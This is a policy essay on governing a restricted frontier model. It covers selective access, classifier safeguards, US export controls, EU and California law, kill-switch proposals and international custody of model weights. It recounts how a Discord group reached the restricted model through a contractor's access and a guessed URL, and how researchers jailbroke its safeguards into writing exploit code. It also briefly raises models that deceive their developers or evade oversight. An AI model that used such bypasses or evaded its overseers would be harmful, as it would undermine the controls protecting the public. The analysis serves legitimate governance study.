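A small group got around the restriction on Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group, from a private Discord channel, reached the model by guessing its web address. One member was a contractor for Anthropic, according to Fortune's (2026) summary of a Bloomberg report, and the group also used information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The group reportedly kept using the model, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access about two weeks after the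 launch.

Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. These accounts contain no indication that the group obtained the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. The incident is still a poor result for a programme meant to control who used the model. The group got in through the contractor's access, and each organisation added to the programme brings more employees and suppliers whose access could be misused in the same way.

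### One model, two products

On 9 June, nine weeks after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave the Glasswing partners the same underlying model, with its cybersecurity safeguards removed, as Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, and Anthropic expected the partners to find it about as capable or somewhat better. Anthropic had kept its word, since it had said only that it didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. But a developer can keep a restriction that names one model and still sell the same abilities under another name.

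The two products differ in their use of classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When the classifiers flagged a question to Fable 5 about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model by distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. OpenAI later limited Astra's cyber abilities in a broadly similar way. Such a system protects only against misuse by customers, because anyone who stole the weights would have the unrestricted model, regardless of the name it was sold under.

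Anthropic had to interrupt this arrangement briefly when the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5. In late June the government let more than 100 "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026).

In August Anthropic added an intermediate form of access. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security tools that run the model in the background. A customer submits code and receives a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but can't ask the model for an attack because they can't instruct it directly. This is probably the most promising form of access for a model with dangerous skills. It still requires a check on whose code the customer submits, because a flaw in a shared open-source library affects everyone who uses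 it.

In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) opened applications to security teams in general, with three tiers of access, and the Glasswing members moved into one of them. When Anthropic launched version 5.2 of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, it offered Fable to everybody, with safeguards, and Mythos to organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research that applied and passed vetting (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview had cost.

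### Who gains from selective access

The main argument for selective access is that it gives defenders time, and it did give them some. In June Anthropic expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and OpenAI released Astra in September, five months after Glasswing began. Partners used the time to find more flaws than anyone had before, but they and the volunteers who maintain open-source software were much slower to fix them, at least in the months for which there are figures. Until a flaw is fixed, finding it mainly adds to a list that someone could steal. More money for maintainers, such as the $35 million in credits that Anthropic announced in August, may therefore do more good than admitting another hundred companies.

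The time gained by restricting access is also short. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5, from the company's cheaper range, scored 67.6% on a test of simulated cyberattacks with its safeguards off, while Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. A company that restricts only its most dangerous model soon has to restrict its ordinary ones too, as Anthropic now does.

Critics can point out that selective access favours those the developer chooses. Anthropic intended this, and wrote of giving important defenders an "asymmetric advantage". The first partners included some of the world's richest companies, three of which also sold access to the model through their cloud services. When Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations, it thought that hundreds of thousands would eventually need such tools. Governments also benefited, from early research results and a say in who got Mythos 5. This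 unequal access is well documented, but there is no comparable evidence that a partner used the model to harm a competitor, or that a government used it to attack anyone. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run this kind of work, but in November it was still deciding on applications itself.

It is harder to tell whether the prospect of revenue shortened the restriction. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later, it declared its own safeguards "robust enough". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also noted how fast the company had moved. At the time, Anthropic had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, after raising $65 billion at a valuation near $1 trillion, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic boosts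 Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in 15 countries*.

The timing looks bad, and commercial pressure is a plausible part of the explanation, but the dates alone don't prove a motive. The safeguards had been in development for months, and Anthropic had some evidence that they worked. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on any request, and didn't find one, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Nobody outside the company could have stopped it from making the decision itself.

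Finally, an organisation with restricted access might use the model to speed up AI development. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia all build AI models or the chips that run them, and only the terms of use limited them to security work. No evidence has emerged that they broke those terms. Anthropic clearly did use Mythos Preview to develop AI, as it was entitled to. Since June the public has been able to do the same with Fable. Anthropic advertises version 5.2 as well suited to the cycle of measuring, changing and improving that makes up machine-learning research. The safeguards it describes cover hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation, but not AI development.

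## Claude Fable 5 and government power to restrict a model

Anthropic itself decided who could use Claude Mythos Preview, but the US government restricted access to the models that followed. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or its less restricted version, Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers worldwide and restored access on 1 July. This is a rare case of a government forcing a developer to withdraw a working model, though it was not a training halt because the order did not restrict what Anthropic could train.

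### What Commerce ordered

The order was a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply. He justified the order by saying that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain what they would use them for.

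The order allowed Americans to keep their access, but they lost it too because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Everyone lost access to Mythos 5, including the Glasswing partners. Anthropic's other models stayed on sale.

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had used prompts to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, described this as making a cyber weapon usable. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents Sacks' account alongside Anthropic's. According to Sacks, the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only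 when the company refused.

Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and repair it. It later found in tests that eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had a stake in this finding, but the other models were available for anyone to test. If the finding is right, the Amazon report was a weak reason for withdrawing Fable 5 in particular. A serious failure of Fable's safeguards would still have been dangerous, since Anthropic described the underlying model, Mythos 5, as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

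### What continued inside Anthropic

The order restricted who could use the models but not how, so Anthropic's American staff could lawfully keep running both and use them to write code, generate training data or design a successor. Anthropic did not say in either of its public accounts whether they did. A spokesperson declined to comment on whether foreign-born staff would lose access, according to LBC.

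Anthropic probably continued some internal use of Fable 5 while the model was off sale, because it developed a new safeguard for it during that time. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards, which is hard to do without running the model.

The order was severe for foreign staff and may have been self-defeating. Rozenshtein warned that it could keep the model from some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Commerce dealt with part of this two weeks later. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that a second letter, dated 26 June, let Anthropic's foreign employees, selected partner organisations and those organisations' foreign employees use Mythos 5. The letter did not exempt anyone from the controls on Fable 5, so a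 Canadian researcher at Anthropic could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but still needed a licence for the safer Fable 5.

### Why the restriction ended

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. The announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cites a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted.

The most visible change was a new classifier for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CAISI's researchers agreed with Anthropic that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong, which is surprising if the old ones had justified a worldwide restriction.

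Anthropic also promised to give government officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and significant computing power for government testing and research. Some of this built on existing cooperation. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick had already mentioned a commitment to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

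It is hard to know whether the classifier or the promises mattered more. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, had asked Lutnick on 18 June what criteria Commerce would use to lift the restriction and who would decide. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they also asked whether Commerce had judged other companies' models by the same standard. Without answers to those questions, another developer can't tell from this case what it would have to do to get a model back on sale.

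### What export law can reach

Export controls normally work through published lists of goods and technologies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls, can act faster by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately. According to Just Security, BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

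Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and the other allows a licence requirement where exports might serve foreign military intelligence. The restrictions extended to Anthropic's employees through the rule on "deemed exports", which treats a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national in California as having exported it to that person's home country.

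Export control law applies most clearly to model weights. If BIS can control the weights as technology, giving them to a foreign employee may well be a deemed export. But customers never receive the weights. They send questions to Anthropic's servers and get answers back. BIS had advised industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

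Commerce could argue that giving access to a model amounts to releasing it, because a rival can distil the model by collecting its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the finished software, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished software. Distillation is a bigger practical problem than that comparison suggests, as MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with Claude show, but this seems a better argument for changing the law than for reading it more broadly. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order, and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later.

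Even if Commerce's reading is correct, export law gives a regulator little power over a halted model, because it governs who may receive technology. A company could run thousands of copies of a model for AI research in an American data center, with American staff, and export nothing. Commerce can't use an export control to order a company to stop running a model in the United States, or to seal or delete it. It does have leverage over a company that wants foreign customers or employs foreign researchers, because it can attach conditions to a licence.

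Such a restriction at least targets the right people when a model's danger is misuse by hostile foreigners, but it does not cover the most dangerous use of a model that deceives its developers or can automate AI research.

### The European and Californian laws

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a more direct power. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's supply, or to withdraw or recall the model. It can also require measures to reduce a "systemic risk", the Act's term for a serious risk of large-scale harm in the EU. The Commission's power to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026, a month after Fable 5 returned. The Commission can fine a developer that disobeys up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

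The terms "withdraw" and "recall" come from product safety law. Withdrawing a product stops further supply, and recalling it also deals with copies that customers already have. A recall may work less well for an AI model than for a faulty toaster, because it returns the model to the developer, which may be where the danger is.

The Commission's best way to restrict a developer's internal use of a model is probably its power to require risk reduction. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks that arise from development as well as from sale and use. The Commission could argue that, to meet that duty, a company has to lock up the weights or stop using the model to build successors. But Article 93 doesn't mention sealing or deletion, and a developer would have good grounds for challenging an order to destroy a model when secure storage would also reduce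 the risk.

The Act is even weaker against a model that never reaches the European market. According to its preamble, a developer's own model should not count as on the market if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could try to keep a halted model within that exception, though this would be harder to justify if the model helps run or build something the company sells.

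California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers internal use of AI models but gives officials no power to stop it. The largest developers must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally will evade the company's oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

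California could learn about a dangerous model from these summaries before the developer announces it, although state law keeps them out of public records requests. A company that reported a serious internal risk and kept using the model might still be complying with its reporting duty. The state could act if the company had broken its own published framework or made a false statement, but the law does not authorise an order to seal or delete anything.

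### Blocking internal deployment

Dario Amodei's proposals go further. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published days before Lutnick's letter, suggests that the US government should be able to block or reverse a model's release after outside experts have tested it. The power would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse.

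In November, Amodei extended the idea to activity inside companies. In the passage Lifland quotes, the government could block commercial releases and "internal frontier training/deployments" if they presented an unacceptable risk to the public. This is the only power considered here that would clearly let a government stop engineers from using a halted model. The waiting period in the same proposal would only delay one kind of use.

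If a company may neither sell a model nor run it, the model is sealed in practice. But a ban on deployment does not by itself require the company to encrypt the weights, account for copies or secure earlier checkpoints. A law would have to add those duties, along with rules for letting safety researchers run the model. Amodei's passage on blocking does not cover deletion.

| Power | Supply to customers | The developer's own use | Sealing the weights | Deleting the weights |
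|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls, as used on Fable 5 | Could stop foreign customers; in practice stopped everyone | Could stop foreign staff only | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Can restrict, withdraw or recall | Perhaps, to reduce a systemic risk | Perhaps, on the same ground | Not mentioned, and hard to justify |
| California's SB 53 | No power to stop it | Risk assessment and reports | No | No |
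| Amodei's November proposal | Could block release | Could block deployment and training | In effect, if the order forbids all use | Not proposed |

The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete models as a remedy for misusing people's data, not because the models were too capable.

Congress is considering a narrower proposal. In July Ted Lieu, who had also signed the letter to Lutnick, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with the Republican Nathaniel Moran. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to do so. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes the trigger as catastrophic harm by a deployed model, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an order. On that reading, a model that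 had failed a test but not yet caused such harm would not qualify.

### Political use, secrecy and appropriation

The Fable case gave critics good reason to worry that the government could use its power to restrict models for political ends. The Pentagon had already tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company was fighting it in court. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, said the export controls were further proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills.

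Two weeks later, however, the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. OpenAI agreed, though its chief executive called this bad news, and by 8 July it had approval for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats the request as a sign that cooperation had become voluntary in name only. The request also weakens the suggestion that the government only wanted to punish Anthropic. Officials may have had a real security concern and also enjoyed acting on it against Anthropic.

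More openness would have made the motive easier to judge. The public saw Lutnick's letter only because Bloomberg published it. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. In August the administration finished a voluntary framework for cooperating with developers before they release new models. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and it was still secret in mid-October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

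Another question is how much evidence should be enough to restrict a model. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* similarly points out that all software has flaws that need patching. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would measure how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. The technique in the Amazon report would score low on the first measure if weaker models could do the same. Companies shouldn't have the last word on such a scale, but a court could use a published one to review a decision.

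A government that can stop everyone else from using a model may also want it for itself. Nothing in the public record of the Fable case suggests that officials took the weights. But Anthropic promised them earlier access and more computing power while its two newest models were under restriction, and a harsher government could demand much more. Amodei warned in his June essay that a state with powerful AI could monitor every citizen or command drones that obey unlawful orders. A halted model would be more tempting because it may be the most capable in existence and few outsiders would ever see it running. One protection would be to let the agency that blocks a model test it, but bar that agency and the rest of the government from using it for anything else.

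The proposed safeguards are mostly procedural. Amodei wants outside assessment, a limited list of risks, and protection against favouritism and secret decisions. The Center for American Progress wants temporary restrictions, compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. Lifland supports a blocking power but doubts that any procedure can remove disputed judgements while the science of assessing risk is so immature, and would still rather have the government make those judgements than leave companies to weigh risks to the public against their own interests.

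Legal procedures take time, and a developer can do a lot of research with a model before they finish. A law could let an emergency order take effect at once and expire after a month unless the government defended it before a judge and published a summary of the evidence. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a one-month limit would not have forced Commerce to lift them sooner.

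## Draft international agreements and custody of weights

A national order restricting a model does little to reassure other governments. If the US government told an American company to stop using its best model, the Chinese government would have to trust that the company had complied, and vice versa. Two detailed proposals would replace some of that trust with inspections, under an agreement led by the United States and China. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026. No government has adopted either proposal, and both are far more specific about chips and training than about what to do with a model that turns out to be dangerous.

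### Existing models under the MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles, each with a commentary. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would make policy by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would organise inspections and set detailed rules, and either council member could veto its decisions.

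Article IV limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses.

| Training | Operations | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any run | Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| New model | 10^22 to 10^24 | Report in advance, use only listed techniques, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| New model | Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | 10^22 to 10^23 | Same approval as for a new model |
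| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 | Banned |

The upper limit for new models is deliberately low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations.

Models that already exist may keep running. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 that had passed 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Many were already public, so nobody could have stopped people from using them. A developer could keep selling its strongest model and using it internally.

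The developer could not train the halted model much further. By the draft's figures, a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips would use up the allowance of 10^23 operations in about 17 minutes. That might be enough to correct a small fault, but not for a long course of reinforcement learning. Read literally, the limit applies to each run, so a developer might try to split one long course into several short ones. Inspectors would see every run above 10^22 operations and could refuse it.

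The hardware rules are stricter. Under Article V, any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility within 120 days. Private owners keep their chips, but Article VII puts the facilities under continuous inspection, and owners must switch the chips off if inspectors can't be confident that no banned training is going on.

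Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research into training methods that would work outside monitored facilities, better AI chips, and better ways of making them. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, is still allowed. Each country has to prevent prohibited research by anyone in its territory, so a company could not avoid the ban by giving the work to a model.

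Catching a company that tried would be harder. Article IX relies on interviews with researchers, records of where they work, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. These methods could plausibly work for people, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff between them. But a thousand copies of a model have no employment records, and only the auditors would have much chance of noticing what they were doing. The chip inspections wouldn't help much, because they are mainly meant to tell training from inference. Scher and colleagues concede that it is much harder to check that an existing model isn't doing dangerous work.

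### What the draft leaves out

Scher and colleagues hope that the halt will begin before anyone trains a dangerous model, and the draft depends on this. In August 2025, they thought that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They write that if such a model did exist, governments would also have to control inference, using more invasive measures than the draft contains. METR's findings about Anthropic suggest that governments would now need those measures from the start.

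No article orders anyone to seal, hand over or delete a model's weights, though several come close.

- Under Article IV, the technical body can demand checkpoints from a monitored training run and pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour. A country that discovers a run above the limits must report and stop it. Neither rule covers the partly trained model that remains.
- Article XIII lets the technical body test models trained under the agreement. The results inform the limits on later training and research, and a bad result has no set consequence for the model itself. An older model that nobody has trained further falls outside the article.
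- Article XI lets the council restrict a country's AI activities or make it give up hardware. The council could perhaps use this to forbid running a model, but only after a violation, and a model can turn out to be dangerous without anyone having broken a rule.
- Article I forbids countries to deploy superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A model that is merely very good at hacking doesn't meet that definition.

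The draft agreement covers chips in more detail than weights. A broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies that it has been destroyed. Weights have no such certificate, although a copy of a halted model could do more harm than a broken chip. The council can amend the agreement by consensus, so the United States and China could add a rule for weights when they needed one, but the model would stay with its developer until they agreed.

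### What Plan A allows

AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, describes Plan A as a recommendation in the form of a story in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the reasoning as being that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

In *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, countries first declare their computing power and pause all new training runs, probably by having inspectors verify that chips are doing only inference. Buteau's *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast* describes existing models as still available for products and safety work during the pause. The scenario's halt lasts about six months, in 2029, and also stops AI research that needs a lot of computing power, so a company would gain much less from using its newest model to develop the next one.

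Development then resumes under joint rules. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, divides data centers into two kinds. Inference data centers may run only models on an approved list, and only checked outputs may leave. Training, experiments and any AI that works on AI research belong in research data centers, where American and Chinese auditors and monitoring devices make sure companies log their activities. The companies still own the machines.

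In the research data centers, the weights are stored in a database that no human can view directly. The data centers also cap outgoing data at about one megabyte per second. At that speed, a thief using the whole connection would need 18 days to copy out Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes. That is not very long, but a public database also keeps a copy of everything that leaves, so the thief would have to disguise the weights as something else.

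The approved list is the closest the supplement comes to a rule on what happens to a halted model. If the two governments took a model off the list, no inference data center could run it. The supplement does not require anyone to seal or delete the weights afterwards, and it has no separate procedure for deciding that a model has become too dangerous to keep. The governments are supposed to agree on which capabilities are too dangerous. A critical post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has no way to settle disagreements between them except by threatening each other's data centers. This matters a good deal for a halted model, because the country whose company made it will nearly always judge it less dangerous than the rival country does.

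Plan A would let outsiders run the same experiments as a company's researchers, including on checkpoints, and Cotra supports extending this access to fine-tuning. Such access could be very useful if a halted model had deceived its developers, since many more people would be looking for the cause, but it would be reckless if the model could design a biological weapon. The supplement has a more closed alternative that would suit such a model better, in which researchers and auditors work inside a secure boundary and publish only redacted reports.

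The AI Futures Project recommends against publishing the weights of frontier models, because secret projects could use them and anyone could remove their safeguards. Under the same critical post, a reply defending *AI 2040* suggests that the plan would still work reasonably well without this ban. That may be true of the plan as a whole, but no custodian can take charge of weights that are already public.

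### Proposals for an international body

Other proposals would take the most advanced models out of companies' hands. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes a single international body with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. It is listed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield suggests that the United States and its allies could carry out frontier training runs in a joint public-private project. Under this plan, countries without certified regulation of their own could not import advanced chips. In both cases, joint development would probably lead to joint custody, because the body that trains a model has its weights from the start.

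A model that has triggered a halt is a harder case because a company already has it, and somebody must persuade or force the company to give it up. The closest precedent is the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946. It would have put the world's dangerous nuclear materials and plants under an international authority, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States offered to give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first and refused to give up its veto, and the plan failed. Guerreschi is now campaigning for an AI treaty between the United States and China patterned on the Baruch Plan.

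Like the United States in 1946, a country with the leading model would want to see inspections working in China before it handed anything over, while China would want the model locked up before it let inspectors in. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that he favours starting with American regulation and then inviting China to match it. This could mean sealing a halted model under American supervision first and adding a Chinese lock later, in exchange for the same treatment of a Chinese model.

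The developer would also want compensation. Scher and colleagues point out that the US government can take private property for public use if it pays for it, though they are discussing chips. A model that earns billions would be very expensive to take. The government might pay much less for a model it had already forbidden the owner to run or sell, though the owner would surely dispute the price.

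### Keys, runs and vetoes

A body that only stores halted models would have a much smaller job than one that builds new models. If it encrypts the weights and divides the key among several holders, most of its rules could follow from how many holders are needed to unlock the file. That number determines who can use the model, stop others from using it, or destroy it. The table assumes that no other copy of the weights or the key exists.

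| Arrangement | Who can open the model | Who can block a run | Who can destroy the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The custodian has the whole key | The custodian alone | The custodian | The custodian |
| The United States, China and the custodian each have a part, and all three are needed | All three together | Any one of them | Any one, by deleting its part |
| The same three each have a part, and any two are enough | Any two | Any two | Any two, by deleting their parts |

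Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept an arrangement that lets the other open the model with only the custodian's help. The remaining option is to require all three to agree. This protects well against seizure, since soldiers who stormed the building would get a file they couldn't read. The drawback is that any of the three could permanently destroy the model, either on purpose or by losing its part of the key. That risk seems acceptable for a model that several governments consider dangerous.

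The rule doesn't protect the rest of the world from the United States and China acting together. In the MIRI draft, those two countries appoint the head of the technical body and can recall them, so giving that body part of the key would add little protection. It would be better to give that part to a group of other countries. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that countries without frontier models of their own must either depend on American or Chinese AI or limit their use of it and become weaker. Such countries have good reason to want a say in when a very powerful model runs.

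Encryption protects weights in storage, but running the model requires decrypting them into the chips' memory, and during that time the host country could try to seize the chips and the weights. The runs should therefore be short and take place in a small facility with only enough chips for a few copies. Plan A uses location as a safeguard for its large data centers. China's new ones go to Canada and America's go to Mongolia, where each country would find its own data centers hardest to defend against the other. A custodian's facility could be in a country that neither of them controls. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects to hosting data centers in third countries, but hosting a room with a few hundred chips is a much smaller commitment than hosting a national computing industry.

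The MIRI draft requires on-site American and Chinese inspectors to approve each larger training run in writing. A custodian could apply the same rule to inference on a halted model. This risks deadlock, and a government could withhold consent to win a concession on something else. To limit these risks, the parties could agree in advance on a list of standard tests, each with a maximum number of chips and hours, and require new consent only for anything beyond the list.

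Stopping a run should be easier than starting one, because a mistaken start could let the model out, while an unjustified stop loses researchers some time. Either government should therefore be able to stop a run immediately. The draft's emergency rule lets the head of the technical body change training limits immediately, for thirty days, if waiting would be a security risk. Copying this rule for opening a sealed model would be a mistake, because thirty days is plenty of time to misuse the model.

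### If the agreement collapses

Custody may have to outlast the agreement that created it. According to Friedman, Plan A's developers estimate about a 48% chance that their deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk is constant, that is a little over 6% a year, and only about one such deal in seven would last thirty years without collapse or serious impairment. The estimate is for a far more ambitious agreement than one on a few sealed models, but the custodian could hardly count on decades of goodwill.

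An agreement's rules for what happens to the weights if it collapses also affect how likely it is to collapse. Returning the weights to the developer gives its government an incentive to leave, while giving every party a copy spreads a dangerous model just as the agreement ends. Automatic destruction avoids both problems, but it would also give a country with weaker models a reason to leave, since its rival would lose more.

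Dividing the key among the parties is simpler. If they stop cooperating, nobody can assemble the key, and the model stays locked without a working institution to guard it. A country could delete its own part to make sure of this. The custodian would need one more rule, that a notice of withdrawal stops all runs immediately, so that no decrypted copy is in use during the dispute. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing country must surrender or disable its large chip clusters. It must also give up other "ASI-enabling assets", which could arguably include weights, though the draft's example is chipmaking equipment.

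Plan A calls for destroying the data centers in response to collapse. This would slow everyone down but would not eliminate the models, because any saved copy of the weights would run again on chips that survived or were built later.

### Whether the custodian may run the model

A custodian has as much reason as a developer to let researchers study a halted model. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body is already expected to test models in its own facilities, and the draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations. A custodian could let visiting researchers run their experiments on site and take out only reviewed results. It should be much more reluctant to let them use the model as a research assistant.

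Running the model for public benefit is more doubtful. A halted model might find flaws in the world's software or help design a vaccine, and Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK shows that such work can be valuable. A custodian that refused all such work would face growing pressure as the lost benefits became clearer. But wider access would increase the risks of misuse and distillation. A custodian that earned fees or political support from popular services would also have a reason to keep expanding them, and might end up operating like an AI company.

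A narrow version could work. The custodian's own staff could run the model on specific problems that governments had approved, such as searching for flaws in widely used software, and send the results only to those who could fix the flaws. No outsider would write instructions for the model. Countries without frontier models could propose some of the problems, which would give them a share of the benefit without a copy of the weights.

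### A single target and a concentration of power

A model would be safer from theft with a custodian than with a company that uses it, as long as the company has really given up its own copies. The custodian would keep one encrypted copy offline, while a company using the model has copies on many networked servers that staff work with every day. Critics can fairly object that custody would gather the world's most dangerous models in one place, which would attract every capable intelligence service.

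The parties could also leave the encrypted weights in the developer's own building and divide the key between the governments and the custodian. This would avoid making an extra copy, and the company would still lose the power to decide whether to run the model.

The worry about power is more serious for a body like MAGIC than for a store of sealed models, because a monopoly on building advanced AI could make whoever controlled it stronger than any government. Scher and colleagues reply to a similar charge against their own draft that the alternative might leave perhaps one to ten people at a private company in control of the first superintelligence. That is a fair objection to unregulated development, but it doesn't show that an international monopoly would be safe. A custodian of halted models is easier to defend, because it doesn't have to own the chips needed to run them at scale or be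 able to unlock them alone. It could also publish a record of every run. But even the AI Futures Project, which relies heavily on public records to expose abuse, accepts that such records could fail if the American and Chinese governments colluded to keep secrets.

Custody might also prevent a cruder concentration of power. A commenter on the project's announcement thought the US government would take over the AI companies if it believed in superintelligence. A government that had promised other countries to keep a halted model locked would find it harder to take the model.

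### Hidden copies and retraining

The most damaging objection to custody is that a developer can hand over the weights and keep a copy. No custodian can rule this out by inspecting the copy it received. But a hidden copy is worth much less if its owner can't run it, and the hardware rules make running it harder. The largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, 16 H100s, has 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3's weights take up 1,560 gigabytes, so the model would not fit without compression or some slower workaround. A company that wanted to run hundreds of copies would have to use declared data centers and deceive the inspectors there.

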